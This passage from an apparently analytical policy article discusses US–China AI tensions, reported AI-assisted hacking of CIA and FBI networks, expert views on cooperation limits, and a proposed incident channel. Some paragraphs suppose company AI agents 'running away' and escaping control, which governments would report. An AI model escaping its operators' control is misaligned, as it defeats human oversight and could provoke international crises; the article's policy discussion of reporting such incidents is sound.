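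Hacking accusations bear more directly on whether either side would believe a warning. Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two weeks later the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to enter CIA and FBI networks, according to The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026).

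The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. It said that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law, and that others were spreading disinformation for political purposes. It also called for more international dialogue and new rules to protect cybersecurity (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Hackeri cu legături în China ar fi compromis rețele sensibile ale CIA*).

Suppose that American officials had thought an unexplained agent from China was 60 percent likely to be an attack, and that these reports doubled the odds, raising their estimate to 75 percent. They could then accept evidence of an accident only if an attacker could forge it at most a third of the time, rather than two-thirds as before. Because the reported tool can run many operations quickly, investigators might also find it harder to tell a spy agency's agents from a company's runaway ones. China would face the same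 problem if it believed that American agencies used similar tools.

These disputes have not stopped the two governments from talking. Their navies held maritime safety talks in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and defence officials had discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But these were scheduled meetings, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone would answer an unexpected call about an AI agent.

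### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in the dialogue because it can help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

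A larger American lead might not make cooperation easier. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans remain anxious about China's progress even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. The people Qian spoke to in Washington had no clear idea how big a lead would be enough. If that is typical, a wider gap alone is unlikely to make American officials more comfortable sharing capability information.

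Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could lead to further cooperation.

McGuire may well be right about broad cooperation on AI, but an incident channel can improve without it. Each government can require its own companies to monitor their AI agents and report escapes within hours, without asking the other's permission. The two governments would have to agree on what should trigger use of the channel and who answers the line, but they could do so without revealing what their models can do. The limit McGuire describes is likely to matter most when they check evidence, because a government that suspects its rival of copying its models or hacking its intelligence agencies will be reluctant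 to let that rival's investigators see its logs.
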